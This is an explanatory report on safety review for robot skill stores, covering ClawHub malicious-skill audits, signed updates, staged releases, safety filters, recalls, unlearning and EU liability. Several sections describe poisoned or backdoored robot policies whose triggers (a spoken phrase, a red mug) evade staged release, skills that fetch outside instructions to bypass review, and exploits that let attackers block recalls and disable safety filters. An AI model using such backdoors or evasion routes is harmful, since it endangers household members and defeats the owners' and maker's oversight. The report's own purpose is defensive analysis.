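Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, began a public test of its store, UniStore, in December 2025. The store offers "actions", packaged programs that make a robot perform a sequence of movements. Users can upload models they have trained, download other people's, and install them from a phone with one click (Liao, 2025, *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing*). The test began with three actions, including a set of Bruce Lee's martial-arts moves. Users may also share work movements, according to the Hangzhou government's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025).

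Unitree fully opened UniStore in May 2026. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026) reports that the store serves only the company's G1 robot and requires a minimum version of the robot's software. Like RoboEarth's check, these requirements cover only compatibility.

RoboStore, a reseller, gives the fullest account of Unitree's instructions to developers in *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*. It says the Developer Manual explains how to build an action, manage its versions and submit it. RoboStore mentions no review between submission and publication. UniStore also has a section where users share datasets, so someone can train a new action on a stranger's recordings. If Unitree checked only finished actions, poisoned recordings could still spread through this section.

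OpenMind, which makes software for robots, opened its app store in January 2026. Developers write apps for the company's operating system, OM1, which runs on several kinds of robot. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reports that the first apps include one that makes a robot watch for intruders and one that makes it follow its user and take selfies. OpenMind's founder imagines thousands more, for work ranging from nursing to cleaning. UNIAN's report doesn't mention any review of submitted apps. A single review standard would hardly suit all of them, since a guard app mostly needs the robot's cameras, while a nursing app may require the robot to touch people.

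Link Craft, a service from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, lets anyone upload a video of a person moving, which its software turns into robot motion (AgiBot, 2025). Contributors don't need a robot or programming skill. Gizmochina's *AgiBot launches LinkCraft* (2025) reports that users can share their material for others to use instantly. If "instantly" is accurate, people can't be reviewing each item before its release, though software might be. No published review rules for Link Craft were found.

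LimX Dynamics, another Chinese company, launched its Skill Store on 30 November 2026. At the event, its founder, Zhang Wei, asked a robot to hand him the water on a table, which it couldn't do until he added a grasping skill from the store. 凤凰网's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that users can download, upload and run skills, and that LimX's tools work with several robot bodies. Someone can film two or three minutes of movement on a phone, and training the robot to copy it usually takes less than 10 minutes. The developer tools include a simulator, but the article describes no review of uploaded skills.

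Testing takes much longer than that. The 300 real trials on the knife skill's test list would take five hours at a minute each, not counting the time to arrange the 60 kitchens. A store that makes teaching this quick will probably receive skills faster than people can test them.

These four companies may review submissions even if no review has been described, since news articles concentrate on what a store can do and a company may not want to tell attackers what it checks. The danger is also limited for now, because today's humanoids usually have someone supervising them. Zhang complains in Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics' Zhang Wei* (2026) that someone has to stand by with a remote control. But a family that buys a robot to save work won't want to supervise it, and it can't judge a review that nobody has described.

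### Written rules that are still a draft

Faraday Future's *Youth Developer Agreement* contains a much fuller procedure. The California company makes electric vehicles and robots, and wrote the agreement for a platform where children aged 5 to 17 will share robot skills. Parents, teachers and other adults are also welcome under the company's *Community Guidelines* (2026). Both documents are drafts, and the agreement still has blanks for the platform's name and the appeals address.

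Under the draft, children must first test a skill in a simulator. The company then reviews it for safety, suitability for children, privacy and malicious code, and nobody may run an unreviewed skill on a real robot. Approved skills must still stay within the company's limits on speed, force and working radius, and the robot must give audible warnings and detect people nearby.

If the company rejects a skill, it normally gives the main reason, and a parent has 30 days to appeal. The company answers the appeal within 10 business days, and its decision is final. Adults who learn that a skill has injured someone, or foreseeably could have, must report it within 72 hours. These reports would give reviewers information about near misses, which injury records don't include.

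The draft doesn't specify which tests a skill must pass, and it sets a deadline for announcing a decision but none for reaching one. The company that rejected the skill also hears the appeal, and it gives users no warranty that the other people's skills it has reviewed are safe. The knife skill might fail for an unrelated reason, because a cautious reviewer could apply the draft's ban on "weapons content" to a bread knife.

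Still, other stores would do well to copy two of its rules. Someone has to look at a skill before it reaches a real robot, and the limits on speed and force still apply after approval, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't remove all the protection.

### What the ClawHub audits counted

OpenClaw is a software agent, a program that uses a language model to do jobs on a computer, such as reading files and running commands. Users extend it with skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Each skill is a package of written instructions, often with code. Faraday Future (2026) announced that its FX Aegis robot integrates OpenClaw so that people can develop skills without programming.

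*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Snyk, found that people published few new agent skills until mid-January 2026, but several hundred a day by early February. Attackers arrived at about the same time. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports an audit of the whole ClawHub registry by another security company, Koi. *ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives a third count.

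| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Malicious skills, 335 of them from one campaign |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Skills that software flagged and people confirmed |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Skills that were "likely malicious" |

Much of Koi's high figure comes from one group that repeatedly uploaded the same kind of attack. Without that campaign, six malicious skills remain, or about 0.2% of the registry. Koi's percentage is a fair measure of a user's risk in picking a skill at random, but a poor measure of the number of attackers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted an attack again if its author republished it under a new name, so repeated uploads raise their figure too.

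The definitions differ as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues used eight automatic scanners, checked the flagged skills by hand, and counted only confirmed attacks, such as password theft, which gave a rate of 1.9%. They also found at least one critical security issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%, so either figure could be quoted from the same audit. *ClawdPwned* judged skills against a published list of weaknesses in language-model software. Its malicious examples include a skill for rigging Reddit votes with many accounts, which harms other people more than the person who installs it.

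Dates explain some of the difference, because the registry was growing daily, but they can't easily explain why Koi found 341 malicious skills and Snyk only 76. Both examined ClawHub around the beginning of February, and Snyk's collection was larger and included skills from the registry's past. Snyk warns that its figure is an undercount. Only a case-by-case comparison of the audits could show how many of Koi's 341 Snyk missed and how many it judged less harshly. A robot store shouldn't plan around either 2% or 12% as a natural rate of abuse.

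The Snyk audit can also be used to estimate roughly how much work a scanner saves. The audit found 534 skills with critical issues, and if the 76 confirmed attacks come from the same collection, about one in seven of those skills was an attack. A store with 300 submissions a day would have to examine about 40 by hand, which a small team could probably manage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that the registry block a flagged skill until a person has reviewed it.

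All 76 attacks triggered the scanners for malicious code and suspicious downloads. People had looked for attacks only among the flagged skills, so the count excludes any that the scanners missed.

ClawHub added automatic scanning after the reports in February. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that the chip maker Nvidia would help it screen skills. The five cases show that scanning alone wasn't enough. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it searched, so its findings don't show whether scanning reduced the share of skills that were malicious.

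One of the five gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that could earn money for its author. A robot skill could similarly tell a family to buy a certain brand of dishwasher tablet. Some reviewers would call that fraud and others advertising, so a store needs to decide in advance how to treat it.

Some agent skills also fetch new instructions or code from the internet each time they run. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such outside dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills. Whoever controls that outside content can change what the skill does without submitting anything for review. In a robot store, this would bypass the rule that any change suspends an approval, so the store should accept only complete packages.

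### A robot skill rated "safe"

At least one outside auditor has rated a skill that controls a robot. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *unitree-robot* (2026) covers a skill by the developer LooperRobotics that passes commands to Unitree robots. The auditor passed the skill and rated its risk level "SAFE". The rating, dated 4 March 2026, is on another registry, skills.sh.

The auditor gives three reasons. The skill accepts only commands that match strict patterns, so a user can't slip in other instructions. Its only outside dependency is a well-known library for calculations. The auditor found no passwords in the code, no access to sensitive files and no unauthorised use of the network.

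These are useful things to know about any program on a home network, and the audit may be entirely accurate about them. The strict patterns also matter for movement, since they limit the robot to actions the developer has defined. But "walk forward" can be one of those actions, and the audit doesn't cover what happens if a toddler is in front of the robot. It includes no measurements of speed, force or distance from people.

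The auditor checks software, so testing a physical robot was outside its scope. But a parent who sees "SAFE" beside a robot's name will probably assume that the robot moves safely. A label such as "no dangerous code or data access found" would prevent that mistake.

### What a review of movement would need

A reviewer could start by asking the author to declare what the skill will do. *ClawdPwned* proposes permission manifests for agent skills, which list what a skill may use. A manifest for a robot skill could give the maximum speed and force, how far the limbs reach, which objects the robot may hold, and whether people may be nearby. The robot's control software could then stop a skill that exceeded its declaration, much as Faraday Future's limits are meant to do.

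A fixed sequence such as a dance is fairly easy to check, because software can replay the joint angles and calculate where every limb goes. If a kick reaches 0.9 m from the robot's centre and the robot drifts up to 0.4 m during the routine, it needs a clear circle with a radius of 1.3 m. The radius should be at least 1.7 m if the robot is 1.3 m tall and might fall over at the edge of its drift. A store could calculate this radius for every dance it receives and show it next to the install button.

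A trained policy follows no single path, so the reviewer has to rely on trials like those on the knife skill's list.

General limits on force can also mislead a reviewer once the robot holds a tool. The effect on skin depends on pressure:

$$\text{pressure}=\frac{\text{force}}{\text{contact area}}$$

Suppose a robot presses with a force of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2 kg bag of flour. If a padded hand spreads that force over 20 cm², the pressure is 1 newton per square centimetre. If the robot instead presses a blade against skin along 2 cm of an edge 0.01 mm wide, the contact area is 0.002 cm² and the pressure is 10,000 newtons per square centimetre. A robot could therefore obey its force limit and still cut someone, so the declaration has to include the objects as well as the arm.

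In LimX's demonstration, Zhang added a general grasping skill and used it to fetch water. A reviewer might test such a skill only with bottles, and the robot might later use it to pick up a knife. Skills can also affect one another. For example, a robot might start a walking skill while still holding something it picked up with a tidying skill. With 20 installed skills, there are 380 ways to run one skill right after a different one. No reviewer could test them all with 300 trials each, so it would be more practical to have the robot refuse certain combinations, such as walking fast while holding anything sharp.

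### How far the comparison with apps holds

Robot stores share the features that attract dishonest authors to phone-app stores and ClawHub. People install a stranger's work quickly and often judge it by its name or popularity. The attackers Koi found gave their skills names similar to those of popular tools to fool people in a hurry. Many robots also have cameras, microphones and access to their owner's accounts, so a malicious skill could steal pictures of a bedroom as easily as an agent skill steals a password. Robot stores can use the defences that software stores already use against this kind of attack.

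The comparison is much weaker for movement. A phone can keep a game away from the user's bank details because the game doesn't need them, but the knife skill can't work without access to the arm, the blade and the room. A game also runs in much the same way in every house, while the knife skill will encounter different drawers, floors and pets. A scanner can recognise code that resembles an earlier attack, but it may miss a dangerous swing of the arm because the same movement is safe when nobody is in the way.

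A bad software-agent skill can also expose a password, but the victim usually chose to install the skill and can change the password. A bad robot skill can cut the hand of a visitor who had no part in installing it, and the injury can't be undone.

ClawHub's audits checked mainly for malice and poor security, but honest mistakes, like the knife owner's swing past her hip, can also make a robot skill dangerous. Attackers on ClawHub mostly wanted passwords, payment details and cryptocurrency, and a dance for a humanoid robot gives them little access to these. Robot stores may therefore see fewer attacks and more accidents than ClawHub. If so, a review that checks only for attacks would miss most of the harm.

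Robot skill stores should also grow more slowly, since a new user has to buy a robot. That gives operators some time, but perhaps not much. ClawHub went from a few uploads to hundreds of malicious skills in about three weeks.

### Who should do the reviewing

The table compares five possible reviewers for a skill like the knife owner's. Stores have little experience with any of them except the operator, so most entries are judgements about how each reviewer would probably behave.

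| Reviewer | Incentive | Expertise | Cost and speed | Accountability | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store operator | Wants a large catalogue and no scandals | Knows its own robots | Cheap; minutes for a scan, days for a person | To customers, who can leave | Usually the same company |
| Paid auditor | Wants to please whoever pays | Can specialise in movement | Expensive; days or weeks | To clients, by contract and reputation | A second auditor |
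| Insurer | Wants few claims | Good once there are past claims to study | Premiums cover the cost; slow for new kinds of skill | To policyholders and regulators | A complaint or another insurer |
| Public body | Wants to avoid blame for injuries | Has to hire specialists | Fees or taxes; probably slowest | To the public, by law | A tribunal or court |
| Peer community | Wants skills that work | Uneven, but knows real homes | Almost free; fast only for popular skills | Very little | Moderators, if there are any |

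The operator is the obvious choice for routine checks, because every skill passes through its computers and it knows what its robots can do. A staff review needn't take long. Unity, which sells software packages made by outside developers, tells them that its review takes at least five business days and that its team gives reasons for a rejection. But an operator that shares in the revenue loses money whenever it turns away a popular skill. Faraday Future promises "highly competitive" revenue shares to developers on its commercial platform, which should attract skills but also gives the company a reason to approve them. Its children's platform has no payments, and families who want to sell a skill are sent to a separate store for adults.

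An auditor's incentives depend on who its customers are. Snyk and Palo Alto Networks publish reports about malicious skills and also sell protection against them, so they gain attention by finding problems. An auditor that wants repeat business from skill developers has an incentive to report no problems. A store could reduce that incentive by choosing auditors at random from an approved list and paying them from a common fund.

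An insurer may be stricter than an operator because it has money at stake when someone gets hurt. Faraday Future's draft requires parents to carry liability insurance that covers the robot, so an insurer could end up paying for harm caused by a skill it has never examined. But insurers set prices from past claims, and household robots have hardly any. An insurer might refuse to cover a knife skill, even if the skill would help a person with arthritis live alone. It would also have little reason to care about harms that rarely lead to claims, such as a robot staring at guests.

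A public regulator would make it easiest for people outside the transaction to appeal. The knife owner's father and her neighbours are not customers of the store, but they could complain to a regulator. The regulator would be too slow to examine hundreds of skills a day, so it could do more good by setting the minimum tests and hearing disputes, though the law may not give any public body that power.

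Peer review takes the fewest resources and brings in people who know things a laboratory doesn't, such as how a skill copes with an old sticky drawer. Faraday Future plans a Report button for children who see something worrying. Popularity may also help identify safe skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, while 5.3% of ClawHub's skills had malicious code, which is only one kind of critical issue. But they didn't scan the rest of skills.sh, and they warn that skill authors can inflate download counts and that some malicious skills had many downloads. Ratings also come too late to protect the first users, which may be acceptable for a spreadsheet tool but not for a robot skill that uses a knife.

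A combination of reviews would serve the knife owner best. The store would scan her package for bad code and run it in simulation. An independent laboratory would test the blade movements, and a different laboratory would hear her appeal if the first one rejected the skill. A dance that needs only an empty room could be released without laboratory testing. After release, users would report problems to both the laboratory and the store, so that the store's operator couldn't quietly ignore them.

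Somebody has to pay for the laboratory test, and the owner is offering her lesson for free. If the laboratory charges $3,000 and 10,000 households install the skill, the test costs each household 30 cents. A version for people who work with one hand might attract only 20 households, and the same test would cost each of them $150. If every skill had to pay for its own review, the people with the fewest alternatives would face the highest price, so the store should spread the cost of testing over all its users.

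## Releasing an approved skill in stages and recalling a bad one

Suppose the laboratory approves version 4 of the knife skill. The store must then deliver exactly that file to thousands of robots and be able to stop them using it if it turns out to be dangerous. An attacker who can substitute another file after approval doesn't have to fool any reviewer.

### Why one key isn't enough

The store can sign the package with a secret key, much as a robot signs its recordings, and each robot checks the signature before installing anything. But if the robots accept any file signed with that one key, a thief who copies the key can send any file to the whole fleet.

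Samuel and colleagues (2010) found that none of the popular software update systems they examined had a principled way to cope with a stolen key. They designed The Update Framework (TUF), which divides the work among several roles, each with its own keys. *Deep Dive TUF* (Cappos and Kuppusamy, 2018) describes four of these roles.

| Role | What it vouches for | Example in a skill store |
|---|---|---|
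| Root | Which keys the other roles may use | Cancels a stolen key and names its replacement |
| Targets | The packages themselves | Confirms that this file is version 4 of the knife skill |
| Snapshot | Which packages belong to the same release | Stops an attacker pairing version 4 with an old list of safety limits |
| Timestamp | Whether there is anything new | Tells a robot that a recall notice is waiting |

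The timestamp key has to sign new statements all the time, so it sits on a computer connected to the internet, where it is easiest to steal. It therefore has very little authority. The root keys can stay in a safe because their holders rarely need them.

TUF also allows a threshold, meaning that a role's statement counts only if enough of its keyholders sign it. Suppose the store, the laboratory and a consumer group each hold a targets key, and robots require any two signatures. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

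$$3\times0.01^2\times0.99+0.01^3\approx0.0003$$

That is 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The store can also release a recall notice even if one keyholder loses a key. The benefit mostly disappears if all three organisations keep their keys with the same cloud company.

A store can also limit which files a keyholder can sign. Linux Pro Magazine's *Software updates and TUF* gives the example of an application whose users write plugins, which other parties sign. A skill store could let the laboratory sign only skills that involve blades.

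As with a signed recording, a valid signature proves who approved the file but doesn't prove that the file is safe. If the laboratory misses a backdoor, the keyholders will sign the backdoored package in good faith and every robot will accept it.

Some robots lack basic protection against altered updates. *CVE-2026-1442 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that an outsider could alter updates for Unitree's robots and the robots would still accept them. The problem appeared to affect all the company's models on sale in February 2026. The entry adds that there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update on a robot without its owner's knowledge.

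### A version for vehicles

Uptane adapts TUF to cars. A carmaker, like a maker of household robots, wants to send different software to different machines at short notice. Keys kept offline are safer but too slow for this, so the carmaker needs keys on a connected computer. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes a solution that uses two repositories. The image repository uses offline keys to sign a list of every approved file. The director repository uses online keys to sign instructions for each vehicle on which of those files to install.

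Someone who steals only the director's keys can't make a vehicle accept a file that the image repository never approved. They could still assign a vehicle the wrong approved file, so the vehicle has to check that the software matches its hardware and isn't older than what it already runs.

In an example from the Uptane standard, a supplier signs new software for a brake controller. The carmaker adds it to the image repository, along with a note of what the software depends on and conflicts with. The knife skill needs such a note because its approval covers only version 12 of the shared model and one type of gripper. A director could then offer the skill only to robots with that model version and gripper.

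### A hundred kitchens first

The director can also send the skill to a few robots before the others. If version 4 has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, the laboratory's 300 trials would probably have missed it.

| Robots with the skill | Uses a day | Faults a day, on average | Time for a 95% chance of at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 30 days |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 days |
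| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | About 7 hours |

If the store takes two days to investigate the first fault and halt the skill, a fleet of 10,000 robots will have about 20 more faults in that time, while a first group of 100 will probably have none.

Releasing a skill in stages delays it for most robots. The first group would take ten days on average to produce one fault, and the store would need to wait at least a month to be fairly confident of seeing one. If version 4 replaces a version that fails once in 2,000 uses, the 9,900 robots still waiting will have about 40 more faults a day than they would with the new version. That adds up to nearly 1,200 avoidable faults over 30 days. A store should therefore release urgent repairs faster than new conveniences.

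Rarer faults will still get through. After 30 days with 100 robots and three days with 1,000, the skill has run 60,000 times. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses has a 45% chance of showing up by then, and it will occur once a day on average across the full fleet.

The table also assumes that somebody reports every fault. If owners report only one in five, the first group will take 50 days on average to produce a report. The store should choose varied homes for this group, because 100 enthusiasts with large, tidy kitchens may never have the jammed drawer that causes trouble. People in the first group bear a risk for everyone else, so they ought to know they are in it and be able to leave.

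Staging does little against a trigger that the attacker can hold back. If the knife skill contains a backdoor that responds to a spoken phrase, the attacker can wait until all 10,000 robots have installed it before broadcasting the phrase. He can follow the release by owning a robot. Staging works better when the trigger is an ordinary object. If one kitchen in 100 has a red mug on the counter, a first release to 100 kitchens has a 63% chance of reaching at least one with the mug, but a sensible attacker would choose a rarer object.

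### Limits that apply whatever the robot has learned

Some faults will reach every robot, so each robot needs limits that no lesson can change. The simplest are caps on speed and force, set in software that skill packages can't alter. Each skill can declare its own lower limits, and the household may want lower ones still. If the maker allows 1 m/s, the knife skill declares 0.5 m/s and the household sets 0.3 m/s, the robot should obey the lowest limit.

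A fixed cap is crude, since a speed that is safe in an empty kitchen may be dangerous beside a child. A safety filter adjusts the limit to the situation. It sits between the policy and the motors, checks each proposed movement, and changes it if necessary. One common design uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a rule that the blade must stay 0.5 m from people, *h* could be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m. The filter allows only movements that satisfy

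$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

Here *dh/dt* is how fast the margin is changing, and α is a positive number that the maker chooses. The margin may shrink no faster than α times what is left of it. If α is 2 per second, the blade and the person may approach each other at up to 1 m a second when they are 1 m apart, 0.2 m a second at 0.6 m, and not at all at 0.5 m. If they are closer than 0.5 m, the blade has to back away.

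When the policy proposes a movement that breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one. It does this in the same way whether the policy was badly taught or backdoored. If the robot starts in a safe situation and always satisfies the condition, it stays safe.

This guarantee assumes that the robot knows where everyone is and can always make a permitted movement. Suppose a child runs at 2 m a second towards a blade 1 m away. The condition lets the gap close at no more than 1 m a second, so the arm must retreat at 1 m a second, which it can't do if it is against a wall. If the camera picture is 0.2 seconds old, the child is also 0.4 m closer than the filter calculates. The calculation also leaves out a toddler hidden behind the worktop.

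The next table applies these limits to ways in which the knife skill could go wrong.

| Fault | Would the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| A fast swing near a person | Yes, if the robot detects the person in time |
| Pressing the blade against a hand | The distance rule would; a force cap might not, because a blade concentrates the force |
| Opening the gripper above someone's foot | Only if another rule controls where the robot may release a blade |
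| Freezing with a knife in the gripper | No, because a still arm breaks no limit |
| Leaving a knife on the counter within a child's reach | No |

In the last case, the robot may have moved slowly in an empty room and obeyed every limit. The danger starts when the child comes in an hour later. The maker could add a rule that knives may rest only in a closed drawer or a block, but the robot would have to recognise that the drawer is closed, and the rule wouldn't help a family whose child can open the drawer. Such a rule is in effect another lesson, and it needs review like any other.

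Filters can also help detect problems during a staged release. If the knife skill triggers the filter once in 200 uses, the first 100 robots will record about five interventions a day, long before anyone gets hurt. A sudden increase after an update would be a good reason to pause the release.

### Withdrawing a package

A recall depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. A useful report includes the versions of the skill and the shared model, what the robot sensed and did in the half minute before the problem, and whether a filter intervened. Pictures from a kitchen are private, so the robot could store this record locally and send it only if the owner agrees. The law may also require some reports. The store also needs to know how often the skill runs, because five dropped knives in 1,000 uses is a much higher failure rate than five in a million.

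A rival could invent injuries to get a popular skill withdrawn. After one credible report, the store can pause new installations, which does limited harm if the report is false. It can then check the robot's records before removing the skill from homes that already have it.

The store then has to find those homes. According to the description of Uptane's demonstration software on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the director receives reports from vehicles about the software they run. A store with similar reports could list every robot that has version 4. It would tell those robots to delete the package and add its hash to a list of files they must refuse, so that a household can't reinstall it from an old copy. If a robot is holding a knife when the message arrives, it should put the knife down before deleting the package.

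A well-designed robot refuses to install a version older than the one it has, because an attacker could offer it an old file with known weaknesses. The Update Framework's *Security* page calls this a rollback attack. The store can still restore version 3 by reissuing the same skill as version 5, with new signatures.

Deleting the skill may also harm somebody who relies on it. A woman with severe arthritis could suddenly lose her help in the kitchen. If the fault appears only when other people are nearby, the store could let the skill keep running while she is alone, provided the robot can reliably tell when she is.

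### Robots that miss the message

An offline robot won't receive the recall. If 500 of the 10,000 robots are offline, together they will keep producing a fault every two days. An attacker can also block the recall on a connected robot by repeatedly sending it the same old files, so that it detects no change.

TUF's remedy is to let trust expire unless somebody renews it. The knife skill's approval might last seven days, and a robot that hadn't received a renewal by then would stop using the skill. The 500 robots would then have at most three or four faults in total after the recall. The drawback is that a robot with a broken internet connection would also stop using a good skill once its approval expired. Approval for a less dangerous skill, such as folding towels, could last a year.

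The robot needs a trustworthy clock to tell when an approval has expired. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that a device without one may fail to receive the latest updates. The robot will treat a valid approval as expired if its clock is far ahead, and will keep using an expired approval if an attacker sets the clock back.

Repairs also take effect much faster when owners don't have to do anything. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms for factories, released a patch in 2026 for a flaw that could give an attacker control of its robots, but TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* points out that the patch has no effect until each customer installs it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that SharkNinja fixed a flaw in its connected vacuum cleaners entirely on its own servers. The same article describes a new public database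 of security weaknesses, in which only 127 of the 255 records about robots (about half) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records about AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have been fixed without anyone documenting it.

### Removing a lesson from a shared model

None of this removes a lesson that the maker has merged into a shared model. The usual choices are still to roll the fleet back to older weights or retrain the model without the bad recordings.

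Retraining may fail if some of the bad recordings remain. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated, and retraining didn't remove the harm even when the researchers left out 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion* that the new model learns the trigger again from the poisoned examples nobody found. A maker who finds only two of three poisoned knife recordings could retrain for weeks and still release a model with a backdoor.

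Machine unlearning tries to change the trained weights directly so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. This takes much less computation than retraining and can occasionally achieve more. In the same experiments, one method removed a simple type of backdoor when the researchers could identify only 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster improved that method, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

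Later tests are less encouraging. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining and are not yet "ready for prime time". *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method kept an image classifier accurate while unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures but couldn't do so with 5,000. Those tests assumed that the owner had identified the poisoned data, which is often the hardest part. *Delta-Influence* (2024) proposes finding poisoned data with influence functions, the mathematical shortcut that CUPID uses to score demonstrations.

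Those results don't come from robots. For vision-language-action models, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, sort examples into behaviour to forget, behaviour to keep, and similar cases that must not change by accident. The core of the method is to adjust the weights θ to minimise

$$R(\theta)-\lambda F(\theta)$$

*R* is the model's error on the behaviour to keep, *F* is its error on the behaviour to forget, and λ sets how much forgetting matters. *F* is subtracted, so training makes the model worse at the unwanted behaviour. Further terms protect what the model has learned about images and push it away from its original unwanted responses.

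In Ranjan and Polyzou's main test, OpenVLA still behaved in an unsafe or disallowed way in 5% of probes after the full treatment, and it succeeded at 78% of its ordinary tasks. A cruder method that only increased *F* also reached 5%, but success on ordinary tasks fell to 40%. When they changed only the part of the network that processes images, unsafe behaviour stayed at 12%, which suggests that the model stores a habit in several places.

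Compressing the model also brought back some of the unwanted behaviour. Makers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it fits on a robot's own computer. With the strongest compression tested, unsafe behaviour rose from 5% to 8% for the full method and from 5% to 16% for the cruder one. A reviewer who checks a repaired model should therefore test the compressed version that households will receive.

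Ranjan and Polyzou don't claim that their method guarantees erasure, and they leave open whether it removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses the behaviour. They also warn that repeated unlearning could gradually damage the model, which matters to a company handling requests from thousands of teachers. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes a related approach to recurring failures and edits the weights so that the correction lasts.

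The methods in both papers start with behaviour that somebody has already observed. To collect examples for the robot to unlearn, a maker has to know the trigger, such as a red mug that makes the robot drop knives. There seems to be no published test of unlearning on a deliberately poisoned robot policy, so a maker who recalls a poisoned lesson should roll back first and treat unlearning as an experiment.

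### Attacks on the channel itself

All these measures depend on the maker still having control of the robot. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless setup of several Unitree robots, including two humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw gave a nearby attacker complete control, and that an infected robot could infect others within range without anyone's help. In their own demonstration, the researchers simply rebooted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that the spread of an infection in practice would depend on how owners configure and update their robots.

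One of the researchers, Andreas Makris, told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could also stop a robot from installing new software. A recall notice would then have no effect, and the attacker could switch off any safety filter that runs on the same computer. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May and said the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

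In August 2026, another researcher published a similar flaw in Unitree's G1 humanoid, having tested its spread on two robots in one room. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly verified a fixed version at the time. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree reacted faster this time, fixing part of the flaw on its servers in July and releasing new software on 1 September, although the researcher hadn't checked that the software worked.

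The signatures may need replacing during a robot's life. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged government agencies to upgrade their cryptography because of advances in AI and quantum computing. But CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* also quotes a joint government statement that AI had created no "immediate and widespread threat". A robot that stays in a kitchen for ten years should be able to switch to a new signature method.

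A household needs some protection that doesn't depend on the robot's software. Motors too weak to swing a knife quickly would limit the damage even if an attacker had complete control, but the robot couldn't lift a heavy pan. A stop button wired directly to the motors' power supply would also work, provided the gripper holds on to the knife when the power goes off.

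## Who is legally responsible for a taught skill, and who may certify it

Suppose version 4 of the knife skill passes its tests, and a year later a robot running it in Lisbon cuts a visitor's hand. The visitor never bought a robot or accepted anyone's terms. She could seek compensation from the teacher who made the recordings, the household that installed the skill, the store, the reviewer or the robot's maker. Under EU law her best claim is usually against the maker, but the rules are so new that courts haven't settled what happens when the skill came from someone else.

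### Who pays the visitor

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They must show that a product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect and that this caused their injury. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier robots stay under the old rules, although Product Law Perspective (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that a later substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones.

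The Directive treats software as a product however the customer receives it, but it excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A trained policy is clearly software. A written entry such as "kitchen knives go in the drawer" looks more like information, even though a robot acts on it. A recorded motion is harder to classify. The Directive covers digital files that make machines produce a tangible item, such as a design for a 3D printer, but a recording of how to put a knife away doesn't produce an item. A court could still treat the recording as software because the robot executes it.

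The Directive probably doesn't cover the teacher if she gave her lesson away, since it applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It could cover her if she charged for the lesson or took a share of the store's revenue. The visitor could still sue her under national law on carelessness for teaching the swing past her hip, but would have to prove fault.

The maker is liable for a defective robot. It is also liable for a defective component, including software, that someone added within its control, which includes any component it consented to a third party supplying. A maker that approves each skill in its own store has probably consented. However, according to the Directive's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, a maker doesn't consent merely by making an addition technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A maker that lets owners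 install any file could therefore be better protected from liability than one that reviews skills first.

Two provisions weaken this perverse incentive. Under the first, a maker keeps control of a product while it can send software updates, as the makers of most connected robots can, though it is unclear whether that makes the maker answerable for a stranger's skill. The second requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn after sale. Under the recitals, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. The visitor could argue that the robot itself was defective because nothing in it stopped a skill from moving a blade close to her. This seems her stronger argument, because it doesn't depend on who taught the skill.

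| Party | Position under the Product Liability Directive | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
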